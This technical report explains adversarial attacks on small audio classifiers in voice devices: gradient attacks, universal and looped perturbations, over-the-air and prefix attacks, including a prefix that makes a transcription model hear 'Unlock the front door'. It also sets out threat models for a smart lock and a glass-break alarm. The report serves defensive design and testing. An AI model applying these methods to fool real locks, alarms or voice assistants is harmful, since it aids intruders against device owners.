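# Adversarial robustness of small audio classifiers in microphones and voice devices

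## How a voice device classifies sound, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone has deliberately altered its input to produce a wrong one. Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can change the answer. Audio classifiers have the same weakness. Those covered in this report are small neural networks that run inside a device with a microphone. Some do keyword spotting, which means recognising a spoken word from a small fixed list; others recognise everyday sounds such as a siren, breaking glass or a crying baby. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, in audio a quiet extra sound, calculated to make such a network give a wrong answer.

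### From the microphone to the answer

Suppose someone says "stop" to a small robot that responds to ten spoken commands. The microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage. A converter measures that voltage 16,000 times a second and records each measurement, or sample, as a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. One second of speech becomes a list of 16,000 numbers. Engineers usually divide each number by 32,768, so that the loudest signal the format can hold ("full scale") runs from −1 to 1.

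A front end, meaning the steps between the microphone signal and the network's input, usually condenses those 16,000 numbers before the network receives them. *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (Jakuš and Džapo, 2025) describes a typical one. The software cuts the second into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples) and starts a new window every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows overlap and one second yields 98 of them. It fades each window towards its edges, because an abrupt cut would smear energy across frequencies. A Fourier transform then splits each window into frequencies, and 40 filters between 40 Hz and 7.6 kHz each add up the energy in one band. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how the ear separates frequencies.

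The logarithms of those sums, 40 for each of the 98 windows, form a log-mel spectrogram. Many keyword spotters stop there. Jakuš and Džapo go one step further and apply a cosine transform, which condenses the 40 values of each window into 20 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The network then gets a table of 98 by 20, or 1,960 numbers, in place of 16,000. (The choice of front end also affects how easily an attacker can fool the classifier.)

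A convolutional network, the most common kind for this job, slides small filters over the table to detect local patterns, then combines the results into one score per class. A last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the robot stops if "stop" has the highest probability. According to *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025), a classifier for ten keywords usually has twelve outputs: the ten words, background noise, and speech that contains none of those words.

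A voice device has to find words in continuous sound, so it runs the network repeatedly over the most recent stretch of audio and averages the probabilities from successive runs. It acts when the average for some word passes a threshold, then briefly ignores further detections so that one "stop" does not count twice. This is much harder than classifying an isolated one-second clip with the word in the middle. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, trained a baseline model that classified 88.2% of isolated clips correctly, but the same model correctly identified only 46% of the words in a ten-minute continuous recording. Garai and Samui note that the two kinds of score tend to rise and fall together, which gives some justification for experimenting on isolated clips, although a score on those clips does not measure how often a product works.

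### What happens on the device and what happens in the cloud

A robot with a fixed list of commands can do all of this by itself, but a smart speaker shares the work with a server. Its local network listens for one wake word, such as "Alexa", and only after detecting it does the speaker send audio to the server, where a far larger model handles the request. Warden explains that sending every sound in the house to a server all day would be very expensive and would put privacy at risk. The local model therefore has to run continuously on a slow processor, limited by battery power or, in a plugged-in device, by how much heat the device can shed.

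Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe this arrangement for Echo speakers, along with a second check of the wake word in the cloud to catch "false wakes". According to TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests*, three Echo models gave US customers the option of having requests transcribed on the device and sending Amazon only the text. Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon puts an end to Echo device processing at the edge* reported that Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025. Since then, Echo speakers have still detected the wake word themselves, but every recorded request goes to the cloud.

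The harm from fooling a small classifier depends on the system it is part of. On a smart speaker, an attacker who fools it can wake the device or keep it from waking, but this does not let them choose what the device does next. The cloud check helps only against false wakes, because the server receives nothing to check when the speaker does not wake. On the robot, the small classifier is the only recogniser, so a wrong word leads directly to a wrong action.

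### How small these models are

Garai and Samui say these devices typically have less than 2 megabytes of storage. Jakuš and Džapo's keyword spotter has 27,649 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and fits easily, because its file takes up only 30,576 bytes after quantisation cuts each weight from 32 bits to 8. It runs on the MCXN947, an NXP microcontroller with a built-in accelerator for neural networks. With the accelerator, one decision takes 3.8 milliseconds. On the chip's ordinary processor, it takes 228 milliseconds, which allows about four decisions a second and would leave little time for any defence that needs to run the network more than once.

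Jakuš and Džapo report 97.06% accuracy for this model, which listens for the single word "Marvin". Only 195 of the 11,005 test clips contain the word, so a program that never responded would have scored 98.2%. The model detected the word in 180 of those clips and responded wrongly to 309 others. For a one-word spotter, misses and false alarms are therefore more informative than accuracy, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

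Other current models are similar in size. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a benchmark for tiny devices, uses a reference keyword spotter with 38,600 parameters and requires 90% accuracy. Its *Benchmark Suite Results* also lists a newer wake-word test on continuous audio, which allows at most eight false alarms and eight misses.

In *M3Net*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2025) built a network with about 29,000 parameters that correctly classified 97.44% of test clips from UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 everyday city sounds. A version with 31,000 parameters reached 97.03% on spoken commands. The parameter count measures storage but not working memory, and M3Net takes an input of 256 by 256 by 3, which is close to 200,000 numbers and a hundred times the input of the NXP keyword spotter. Jiang and colleagues ran their tests on a data-centre graphics processor. They also split UrbanSound8K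 at random. Its clips are slices of longer recordings, so slices of one recording can end up in both the training and the test set, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

### Speech Commands and ESC-50

Most of the experiments on small keyword spotters use the Speech Commands dataset, which Warden collected at Google. Its second version has 105,829 clips of 35 English words, including 3,872 clips of "stop", from 2,618 speakers. Each clip lasts a second or less and is stored as 16-bit samples at 16,000 per second. Warden wanted the audio to resemble what a device hears, so volunteers recorded themselves on their own phones and laptops, wherever they were. The standard test has twelve categories, ten command words plus "unknown word" and "silence", with an equal number of clips in each. That balance makes scores comparable but doesn't match real use, since almost nothing a microphone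 picks up in a kitchen is a command.

Piczak's *ESC-50* serves the same purpose for everyday sounds. It has 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, including dog, rain, door knock, glass breaking and siren. The clips are recorded at 44,100 samples a second and divided into five folds. Clips from the same source recording stay in one fold, so they don't end up in both the training and test data, as they can when UrbanSound8K is split at random. Human listeners classified 81.3% of the clips correctly. The best model on Piczak's list scores 98.25%, but it is a large network with extensive pre-training. A model designed for very constrained devices scores 87.1%.

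ESC-50 has only 40 clips per class, so each fold tests a class on eight clips. A single clip changes a fold's accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, so small differences between two defences mean little. Piczak also warns that some of the source recordings had already been processed, mostly in ways that narrowed their frequency range, and that this processing may differ by class. A network can learn to recognise the missing frequencies instead of the sound. Such a classifier might also be easier to mislead, since a little noise added to the empty band would hide the cue.

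### The attacker's problem

The clip is x, its correct class is y, and h(x) is the list of class probabilities the device computes. The perturbation δ (delta) is, like x, a list of 16,000 numbers, and the device receives the sum x + δ. The budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make to any one sample, so every entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could drown out "stop" with a recording of "go".

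Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Acoustic Adversarial Attacks in Microphone-equipped Smart Home Devices*, describe the two usual aims of an attack. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, so that a robot told to stop fails to do so. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong class t, so that the robot classifies the command as "go".

The final answer is a poor guide in the search for δ. It stays the same, and then at some point it flips, and until that happens the attacker learns nothing about which way to push. So the attacker works with the loss, written ℓ, the same quantity that training drives down. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class; it is near zero when the network is confidently right and grows as that probability shrinks. The untargeted problem is then

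maximise ℓ(h(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

For the targeted problem Bhattacharya and colleagues maximise a difference:

ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − ℓ(h(x + δ), t).

With the logarithmic loss, this difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "go" to the probability of "stop". When it is above zero, "go" is more probable than "stop", though a third word could be more probable than both. Another common form only minimises the loss for t.

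Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each sample of the input, and adjusts the samples to raise it. The gradient here is a list of 16,000 slopes, one per sample. The standard algorithm for computing gradients can in principle pass back through the front end, because windowing, the Fourier transform, band sums, the logarithm and the cosine transform are all ordinary arithmetic.

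### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest way to use the gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x), y)).

Here ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. The sign function throws away the size of each slope and keeps its direction, +1 where raising the sample raises the loss and −1 where lowering it does. Multiplying by ε spends the whole budget on every sample at once. For a targeted attack, the formula becomes

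δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x), t)),

as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets it out. The class is now t, and the minus sign is there because the attacker wants the loss for "go" to fall.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny changes have an effect using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and there are n inputs, a perturbation that changes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε · m · n. For one second of audio, with 16,000 inputs and ε = 0.01, the shift is 160m. Random noise of the same loudness has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are all about equal in size, the typical shift is around 1.3m, less than a hundredth as much. This is why a device can work near a humming refrigerator but fail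 when it hears a calculated sound that is no louder.

For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range. A neural network is only roughly linear, so the slope at x may change before the samples have moved the full distance ε, and the single step can then overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the best perturbation, so using it alone is a weak test of a defence.

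### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slope afresh after each:

δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇ ℓ(h(x + δ), y))), repeated N times.

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old δ. The step size α (alpha) is smaller than ε, and the gradient is now computed at the perturbed input x + δ. The projection P brings δ back within the budget. With ε = 0.01, for example, it reduces an entry of 0.013 to 0.01. An attack on real audio must also keep x + δ between −1 and 1, because the format can't store values outside that range. For a targeted attack, the step again uses a minus sign and the class t.

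Bhattacharya and colleagues start from δ = 0. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeat the attack from many random points within the budget, and did so 100,000 times each for a handful of images. The resulting perturbations had little in common, but their final losses were all close together, with no outliers. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. This conjecture is why PGD became the usual benchmark, though applying it to audio is an extrapolation because the evidence comes from two small image datasets.

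Bhattacharya and colleagues ran both methods on three keyword spotters trained on Speech Commands. One took raw samples as input, and the other two took log-mel spectrograms. At ε = 0.1, which is not a quiet perturbation, FGSM produced error rates of 83.1%, 79.8% and 88.0%, and PGD with 20 steps produced 100% on all three. The smallest of these networks takes up 1.8 megabytes, about sixty times as much as the one on the NXP chip, so the exact figures may not carry over to a microcontroller.

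### What ε means in sound

If ε = 0.01, the perturbation can move each sample up or down by 0.01 × 32,768, or about 328 steps on the 16-bit scale. In decibels, this is 20 · log₁₀(0.01) = −40, so the perturbation peaks 40 dB below the loudest signal the format can hold. A 16-bit recording easily captures a change of this size. In the best-known image example, by contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph by an amount equal to the smallest step of its 8-bit encoding, which was arguably too fine for the file to record.

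A listener does not compare the perturbation with the loudest possible signal, of course, but with the speech that happens to be playing. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) makes that comparison:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(level of the speech ÷ level of the perturbation).

Level here means the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared sample. FGSM moves almost every sample by exactly ε, so its perturbation has a level of ε. A PGD perturbation can be slightly quieter. The table gives the SNR of an FGSM perturbation for fairly loud speech (level 0.1) and quiet speech (level 0.01).

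| ε | 16-bit steps | Below full scale | SNR, loud speech | SNR, quiet speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33 | 60 dB | 40 dB | 20 dB |
| 0.005 | 164 | 46 dB | 26 dB | 6 dB |
| 0.01 | 328 | 40 dB | 20 dB | 0 dB |
| 0.05 | 1,638 | 26 dB | 6 dB | −14 dB |
| 0.1 | 3,277 | 20 dB | 0 dB | −20 dB |

At 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the speech. With ε = 0.01, this happens when someone speaks softly or stands across the room, and the data includes such clips. Warden discarded recordings whose average absolute sample was below 0.004 on the −1 to 1 scale, because they were probably too quiet to understand. Recordings just above that threshold remained, and an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.01 is louder than the words in them. At ε = 0.1, where PGD reached 100%, the perturbation is as strong as even the loud speech.

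A robust accuracy "at ε = 0.01" therefore mixes clips in which the attack is a faint hiss with clips in which it covers the word. Fixing the SNR avoids this because the attacker gets a smaller budget for quieter speech, but SNR, like ε, doesn't measure what a person would notice. It averages over the whole clip, while a word like "stop" fills only part of a second, and no speech masks the perturbation in the silence before and after the word.

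### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and hence the network's weights. A white-box attacker has the weights and knows everything else about the model, including its front end. A grey-box attacker can feed sounds to the model and read the class probabilities. A black-box attacker sees only the final answer, such as whether the robot stopped.

Papers define "black-box" and "gray-box" differently. Bhattacharya and colleagues call an attacker who sees the probabilities "black-box". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "gray-box" for an attacker with anything between full and minimal knowledge of the model, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights. Its black-box attacker may or may not be able to query the model. Access to the probabilities matters because they shift slightly with every small change to the input, so an attacker can estimate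 the gradient by trial. Bhattacharya and colleagues did this with 64 randomly altered copies of the sound at each of 20 steps, or about 1,300 queries per clip. An attacker who sees only whether the robot stopped gets no such gradual signal and has to work from the points at which the answer flips.

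## Deciding which attacks the device must withstand

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. It has to come before any defence, because a classifier can only be robust against a particular attacker. PGD with ε = 0.1 fooled all three of Bhattacharya and colleagues' keyword spotters on every clip, and a designer who thought a device had to withstand that attack would probably give up. But that attacker could alter a finished recording of the word sample by sample. Someone standing outside a front door with a phone has no recording of what the owner is about to say and no file to alter.

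### Aim, knowledge, queries and route

The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's goal. Blocking a command takes only an untargeted attack, while triggering a chosen command takes a targeted one, which is usually harder. To hide a gunshot from an alarm, an attacker can get it classified as any harmless sound. To cause a false alarm, the attacker must get a harmless sound classified as one of the few that trigger the siren. Hiding the gunshot should therefore be easier in theory, but experimental results are mixed.

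For a mass-produced device, it is sensible to assume by default that the attacker has white-box knowledge of the model. Anyone can buy the device, take it apart and try to read the network out of its memory, and the keyword spotter on the NXP chip is a file of about 30 kilobytes. A designer who assumes the attacker knows less should write down what stops the attacker from getting the file.

An attacker without the model's weights has to query the model, sometimes many times. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes a grey-box attack, which it calls black-box, with settings that allow up to 25 × 30 × 300 = 225,000 queries per clip. On a server with a graphics card, the average attack on a small keyword spotter took 100 seconds, so most attacks must have used far fewer queries. Through a loudspeaker, at one second per query, 225,000 queries would take about two and a half days.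 An attacker can spend that long at home with their own copy of the device, but not on the victim's doorstep, where the device might also block repeated attempts.

The remaining question is how the attack reaches the classifier. An attacker who feeds in a file controls every sample, whereas a played sound reaches the network only after a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone have altered it. A sealed lock with no way to upload audio needs no defence against file attacks, although they are still useful as a severe laboratory test.

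### Attacks on a finished recording

Most of the high success rates in this field come from attacks that start with a complete clip. FGSM and PGD, for example, calculate a perturbation for one recording, which may have no effect on another.

Alzantot and colleagues showed in 2018 that such an attack does not need gradients. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each one by querying the model, then combines and randomly alters the best to produce the next generation. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) gives the genetic attack's success rate as 87% for targeted attacks on a speech-command classifier. *AudiDoS* (Gong, Ramos and colleagues, 2019) notes that Alzantot's tests ran entirely on a computer, with nothing played through a loudspeaker.

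Du and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with a swarm of 25 candidate perturbations. Each candidate moves partly towards the best perturbation it has found so far and partly towards the best that any of them has found. They took 2,000 clips of ten command words and tried to turn each clip into each of the other nine words. The attack succeeded 95% of the time against a small keyword spotter with 96.1% clean accuracy, at an average SNR of 22 dB. Against six much larger networks, it succeeded in 84% to 90% of attempts, at 14 to 18 dB. The settings include a perturbation limit of 800, presumably counted in 16-bit steps, which would make ε about 0.024.

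The averages don't show the large differences between pairs of words. Turning "yes" into "stop" could take 10 iterations, while turning "stop" into "yes" took 160. If a product has one dangerous confusion, such as "lock" heard as "unlock", it needs a test of that pair in that direction.

These are old results on networks that were not trained to resist attacks. They showed that an attacker doesn't need the weights, but they are weak evidence of how a hardened model would perform in 2026. The situation they tested also rarely arises with a microphone. An attacker who can play a recording of "yes", altered so that the device classifies it as "stop", could simply play "stop" unless someone who would object is listening.

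### Why live speech is harder to attack

Suppose instead that the owner is about to tell the robot to stop, and the attacker wants the command to fail. A per-clip attack can't begin until the clip is complete, because even FGSM, which takes a single step, computes that step from the whole clip. By then the robot is already classifying the command.

The attacker therefore has to prepare a sound in advance, and Gong and colleagues identify two things that the attacker will not know: which word the user will say, and when. The timing matters because a perturbation is a list of small changes to the sound, each meant for a particular sample. Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023), in *AudioFool*, note that at 8,000 samples a second, sound travels only about 4 centimetres between one sample and the next. Even an attacker who knew when the word would begin would have to get the loudspeaker's distance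 right to within about 4 centimetres. The attacker also cannot see where the device cuts the continuous sound into overlapping stretches.

### One sound for every word

An attacker who uses a universal perturbation doesn't need to know the word. The attacker calculates a single perturbation that works on as many clips as possible from a large collection, hoping it will also work on other clips.

Abdoli and colleagues used 3,000 Speech Commands clips to make universal perturbations against the network that had won a public competition on that dataset. On the competition's 158,537 test clips, their main method reached 85% success for targeted perturbations and 88% for untargeted ones, at an SNR of about 27 dB. The winning model's score fell to 19%. An attacker may not need much data, since the same method, given a single clip, fooled a network that classifies city sounds 70% of the time, though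 the perturbation was louder, at an SNR of 18 dB.

The perturbations had two weaknesses that matter to someone building a device. First, they often failed on networks other than the one they were made for. Among five classifiers of city sounds, a targeted perturbation made for one succeeded on another in 10% to 25% of cases, and chance alone would give about 10% with ten classes. Untargeted perturbations succeeded in 10% to 70% of cases. Keeping the weights secret therefore has some value, if a designer can manage it. Second, Abdoli and colleagues report that the perturbations did not perform well when played through the air.

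Gong and colleagues also addressed timing. Their denial-of-service attack is meant to stop the device from understanding anybody. It adapts a method from image research that increases activity in every layer of the network at once, so that the patterns that normally distinguish one word from another get lost in false activity. While calculating the perturbation, they repeatedly shifted it by random amounts, moving whatever ran past the end back to the beginning, so that it would not depend on one alignment. The attacker's phone plays the resulting one-second sound in a loop.

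The attacked network had five layers, took raw samples as input, and got 3.4% of words wrong without an attack. With ε = 0.01 and a perturbation not aligned in time with the speech, the error rate rose to 63%, compared with 24% for random noise with the same ε. With ε = 0.02, the figures were 78% and 31%. At ε = 0.001, even a perfectly aligned perturbation raised the error rate to only 18%.

Gong and colleagues then tried the attack on an office desk. A phone beside the microphone played the attack while another phone, 30 centimetres away, played 100 test words. The headline error rate was 78% at ε = 0.02, but the recogniser already got 37% wrong with no attack, and random noise raised that to 48%. The quieter test at ε = 0.01 is better evidence for the attack, because random noise left the error rate at 37% while the attack raised it to 68%. With only 100 words, each percentage could easily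 be off by nine or ten points. They also acknowledge that someone close to the attacking phone, who knew what to listen for, could hear the attack.

Fakih and colleagues design a sound that doesn't need to be timed to the spoken word. Their attack chooses only how strong each frequency should be, converts that choice into a short waveform and repeats it. The result is a steady buzz with much the same mix of frequencies whenever a word begins. It had a success rate of about 95% against a network that takes raw samples, but only 51% to 53% against one that takes MFCCs. Perturbations made without the restriction succeeded 73% of the time against the first network and 74% against the second. A steady sound is therefore not always the attacker's best choice, and how well it works depends a good deal on the front end.

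Their perturbations also transferred between the two networks. A buzz calculated for the MFCC network fooled the raw-sample network as often as one calculated for that network, so it is risky to rely on the poor transfer that Abdoli and colleagues found. The attack would be noticeable, however. The steady sound had its advantage at SNRs between 4 and 15 dB, and Du and colleagues cite a music-industry guideline that noise needs an SNR of at least 20 dB to go unnoticed. Below 4 dB, both kinds of perturbation drowned out the word.

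### Sounds played before the speech

An attacker can also get around the timing problem by using a very short sound. *AdvPulse* (2020) used pulses of less than a second that work at any point during the speech. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) reports that AdvPulse targeted speaker recognition and a classifier of ten commands, and that it worked over the air. AdvPulse is therefore a closer precedent for keyword spotting than GhostPrefix, which targets full speech transcription.

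Liu and colleagues play a universal prefix, a sound of about one second disguised as a phone notification or a car horn, before the victim's speech. They need the transcription model's weights to compute it, and they add random silences of up to two seconds on either side during the computation to allow for uncertain timing. Played through a loudspeaker, the prefix inserted a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript in 91.5% of attempts and replaced the whole transcript with a chosen sentence in 89.5%. Indoors, the loudspeaker was 10 to 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop. Listeners found the prefixes less natural than genuine environmental sounds, rating them 2.4 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the genuine sounds.

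The attack works because each word that many transcription models produce depends on the words before it, so a corrupted beginning affects what follows. A prefix can even make the model end its transcript before it reaches the real speech. A keyword spotter that classifies each second of sound separately lacks this weakness, because the prefix has no effect once it has left the second being classified. A spotter with some memory of earlier sound might be more exposed, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

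The prefix still belongs in the threat model of a whole smart speaker system, because a transcription model on a server takes over after the wake word. One of the phrases Liu and colleagues inserted was "Unlock the front door".

### Hiding an alarm sound, or faking one

Du and colleagues tested their swarm attack on three sound-event models and succeeded in 80% to 93% of attempts, depending on the model and dataset. A clip of something breaking was classified as "crickets" at an SNR of 25 to 30 dB, and a gunshot as "dog bark" at about 18 dB. The models themselves look doubtful. One had a reported accuracy of 99.95% on ESC-50, higher than anything on Piczak's list, yet on a held-out tenth of that dataset, which is 200 clips, a single mistake lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

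Universal perturbations work on these sounds too. On four of the networks that Abdoli and colleagues attacked, a perturbation aimed at "gun shot" caused 90% to 94% of the test clips to be classified as gunshots, and one aimed at "air conditioner" succeeded on 85% to 94%. Hiding a gunshot therefore looks about as easy as faking one, but these are averages over all the test clips, so they don't show how many real gunshots were classified as air conditioners.

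In 2022, Ntalampiras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, reported a far more lopsided result for a detector that sorts street sound into gunshots, car crashes and harmless background with 99.1% accuracy. The best attack turned background into an alarm almost every time, but hiding a real gunshot or crash succeeded in at most about 15% of attempts. Ntalampiras suggests that loud, abrupt events are hard to smooth away. This is plausible because adding a little energy to a quiet part of a spectrogram requires a smaller change than masking a bang.

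Designing around that 15% would be a mistake. FGSM hid events most often, but PGD should do at least as well with the same budget. When it does worse, the cause is probably poor tuning or gradients that give the attack no useful direction, so the detector may have been easier to fool than it looked. The threat model is also inconsistent, because Ntalampiras assumes the attacker knows nothing about the model but uses attacks that calculate gradients from it.

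These results do not show that a burglar could do the same from outside a house. Du and colleagues fed in audio files, Ntalampiras altered the log-mel spectrogram directly, and the perturbations from Abdoli and colleagues worked poorly through the air.

### Laboratory demonstrations and real incidents

Researchers ran all these attacks as experiments, and none of the researchers reports a real break-in or theft that used such a sound. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen attacks on speech recognisers and speaker verifiers from 2015 to 2024. Thirteen of them used physical sound, and every one comes from a research paper. But the list comes from a survey of research, so it can't show whether criminals have tried such attacks.

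Some demonstrations came close to real products. Du and colleagues made recordings that commercial transcription services from Google, Microsoft and IBM got wrong. Liu and colleagues got an open-source voice assistant to name Albuquerque as the capital of the United States by inserting "Give me a wrong answer" before the question. In both cases, the researchers who designed the attack also ran the test.

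Owners might well mistake a real blocking attack for an ordinary fault. The recogniser that Gong and colleagues tested on a desk misheard more than a third of the words even when nobody was attacking it. Makers also already deal with false wakes that no attacker caused. Without an incident rate, a designer has to consider how much harm an attack would do and whether the attacker has an easier way to do it.

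### A smart lock and a glass-break alarm

The two devices in this table are hypothetical. The lock recognises "lock" and "unlock" without a server, and the alarm starts a siren when it detects breaking glass.

| | Smart lock | Glass-break alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Main aims | Open the door; keep it from locking | Hide a real break; cause false alarms |
| Knowledge | Whole model, from a purchased copy | Whole model, from a purchased copy |
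| Queries | Unlimited on the copy, a few at the door | Unlimited on the copy, almost none at the house |
| Route | Small loudspeaker hidden by the door | Loudspeaker outside the window |
| Timing | Unknown: the owner chooses when to speak | Known roughly: the burglar breaks the glass |
| Loudness | Too quiet for the owner to notice | Quiet for false alarms; for a break, whatever the neighbours will ignore |
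| Left out | Altered files, forced entry | Altered files, cut power |

The obvious way to open the lock is to say "unlock", and a recording would also work. Li and colleagues list a 2023 attack that sends spoken commands through physical barriers. Adversarial training doesn't help against these attacks, because the classifier is identifying the word correctly. A lock that opens for a word alone is insecure, so it needs a second proof, such as a code or the owner's phone nearby.

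With that in place, the more interesting attack is on "lock". A hidden loudspeaker loops a universal perturbation while the owner says the word and walks away, so the door stays unlocked. Gong and colleagues ran nearly the same attack in their desk test, with the attacker's loudspeaker close to the microphone. A confirmation tone, or a door that locks itself after a minute, would remove most of the benefit to the attacker and cost less than any change to the network. Both measures also help against plain loud noise, which no classifier can withstand indefinitely.

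The test of the classifier itself should use looped universal perturbations with random starting points, at an SNR of 20 dB for a discreet attacker and 10 dB for a bolder one. Testers should compare each run with one that uses random noise at the same level and one with no added sound. A reasonable pass mark is that the perturbation causes at most slightly more errors than the random noise. Testers should also count separately the cases where the classifier mistakes "lock" for "unlock".

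A glass-break alarm lacks much of the protection that applies to live speech, because a burglar knows what kind of sound is coming and roughly when. The burglar still can't align a perturbation to the exact audio sample, and no two panes break alike, so the attack to prepare for is a universal perturbation calculated from many recordings of breaking glass. It would have to be loud, because glass breaking near the sensor is loud, and a perturbation 20 dB quieter may still be plainly audible in the street.

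The alarm's repeated decisions also make the burglar's attack harder. If five overlapping stretches of sound contain the break and any one of them can start the siren, the attack has to succeed on all five. If it has an 85% chance on each and the outcomes are independent, it succeeds on all five 44% of the time. In practice the stretches share most of their sound, so the true figure would lie between 44% and 85%.

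An attacker needs to fool the detector only once to cause a false alarm. A recording of breaking glass would also set it off, but the people in the house would hear the glass and look for the cause. A quiet perturbation sets off the siren with no apparent cause, and after a few nights of this they may switch the alarm off, so a burglar would no longer have to fool it. The laboratory evidence is also stronger for this attack than for hiding the sound of a real break, so the designer should test it first and count false alarms per night.

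## What rooms, loudspeakers and microphones do to an attack

When an attacker plays a perturbation through a loudspeaker, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change it before it reaches the network. Some attacks that always succeed on audio files never succeed when played in a room. But an attacker can allow for much of this change in advance, so a designer can't count on the room as a defence.

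### How echoes change a perturbation

If someone pops a balloon indoors, a microphone picks up the bang and then weaker copies that have bounced off the walls, floor and furniture. The room impulse response is what the microphone would receive if the bang were replaced by a click lasting a single sample. It is a list of numbers r(0), r(1), r(2) and so on, one for each sample of delay. It depends on the room's size, materials and furniture, and on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so moving a chair changes it.

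Any sound is a row of such clicks with different strengths, and the microphone receives the sum of all their trails. For a perturbation δ, sample n of the received sound is

r(0)·δ(n) + r(1)·δ(n − 1) + r(2)·δ(n − 2) + …

This operation is called convolution and written r ∗ δ. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) uses it to model the whole path from loudspeaker to recogniser. The loudspeaker and the microphone also have impulse responses, usually much shorter than the room's, and all three combine into a single r. The delay is also part of r, so at 16,000 samples a second, the response for a loudspeaker 3 metres away starts with about 140 zeros.

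The user's voice comes from another spot in the room and has a different impulse response. With r₁ for the speech, r₂ for the attack and w for background noise, the network receives

r₁ ∗ x + r₂ ∗ δ + w

instead of x + δ. Even this is a simplification. A cheap loudspeaker playing loudly distorts the sound and adds frequencies that δ did not contain, which no convolution can describe.

The example below shows how a room's echoes can damage a perturbation. The perturbation has six samples, each at the maximum allowed size of 100 steps on the 16-bit scale. The room adds two echoes, one at 60% strength after two samples and one at 50% after three.

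| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played | 100 | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First echo | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | −60 | −60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Second echo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | −50 | −50 | 50 | 50 |
| Received | 100 | 100 | −40 | 10 | 90 | −10 | 10 | 110 | 50 |

Samples 4 and 6 arrive with the wrong sign, and the received sound lasts three samples longer than the original. In a linear model with weights of equal size, the effect of a perturbation is the sum of its samples, where each sample counts as positive if it has the intended sign and negative if it doesn't. That sum is 600 for the sound as played and 310 for the same six samples as received, so the two echoes remove almost half the effect.

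A real room adds thousands of echoes. They are usually measured by reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. The shortest reverberation time in the settings Schönherr and colleagues used was 0.42 seconds, or about 6,700 samples at 16,000 samples per second.

### Perturbations computed for many rooms

An attacker who knew the impulse responses could put them into the calculation, because convolution is ordinary arithmetic and gradients pass back through it. Someone outside the house doesn't know them, so attackers use a large collection of rooms and raise the average loss:

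maximise the average, over many r₁, r₂ and w, of ℓ(h(r₁ ∗ x + r₂ ∗ δ + w), y).

The program picks a new room from the collection every few steps. A perturbation that works across hundreds of rooms has a fair chance of working in one that was not in the collection. The idea comes from image research, where a 3D-printed turtle fooled a classifier from almost every angle because its makers had calculated the pattern for many views at once.

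Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, applied it to DeepSpeech, a speech transcription model. They altered four-second clips of music so that DeepSpeech would transcribe them as a chosen phrase, such as "open the door". An attacker who alters a recording plays x and δ from the same loudspeaker, which makes r₁ and r₂ identical and removes the timing problem. They kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that ordinary equipment reproduces with little distortion. While computing the perturbation, they also applied impulse responses from a set of 615 measurements and added white noise.

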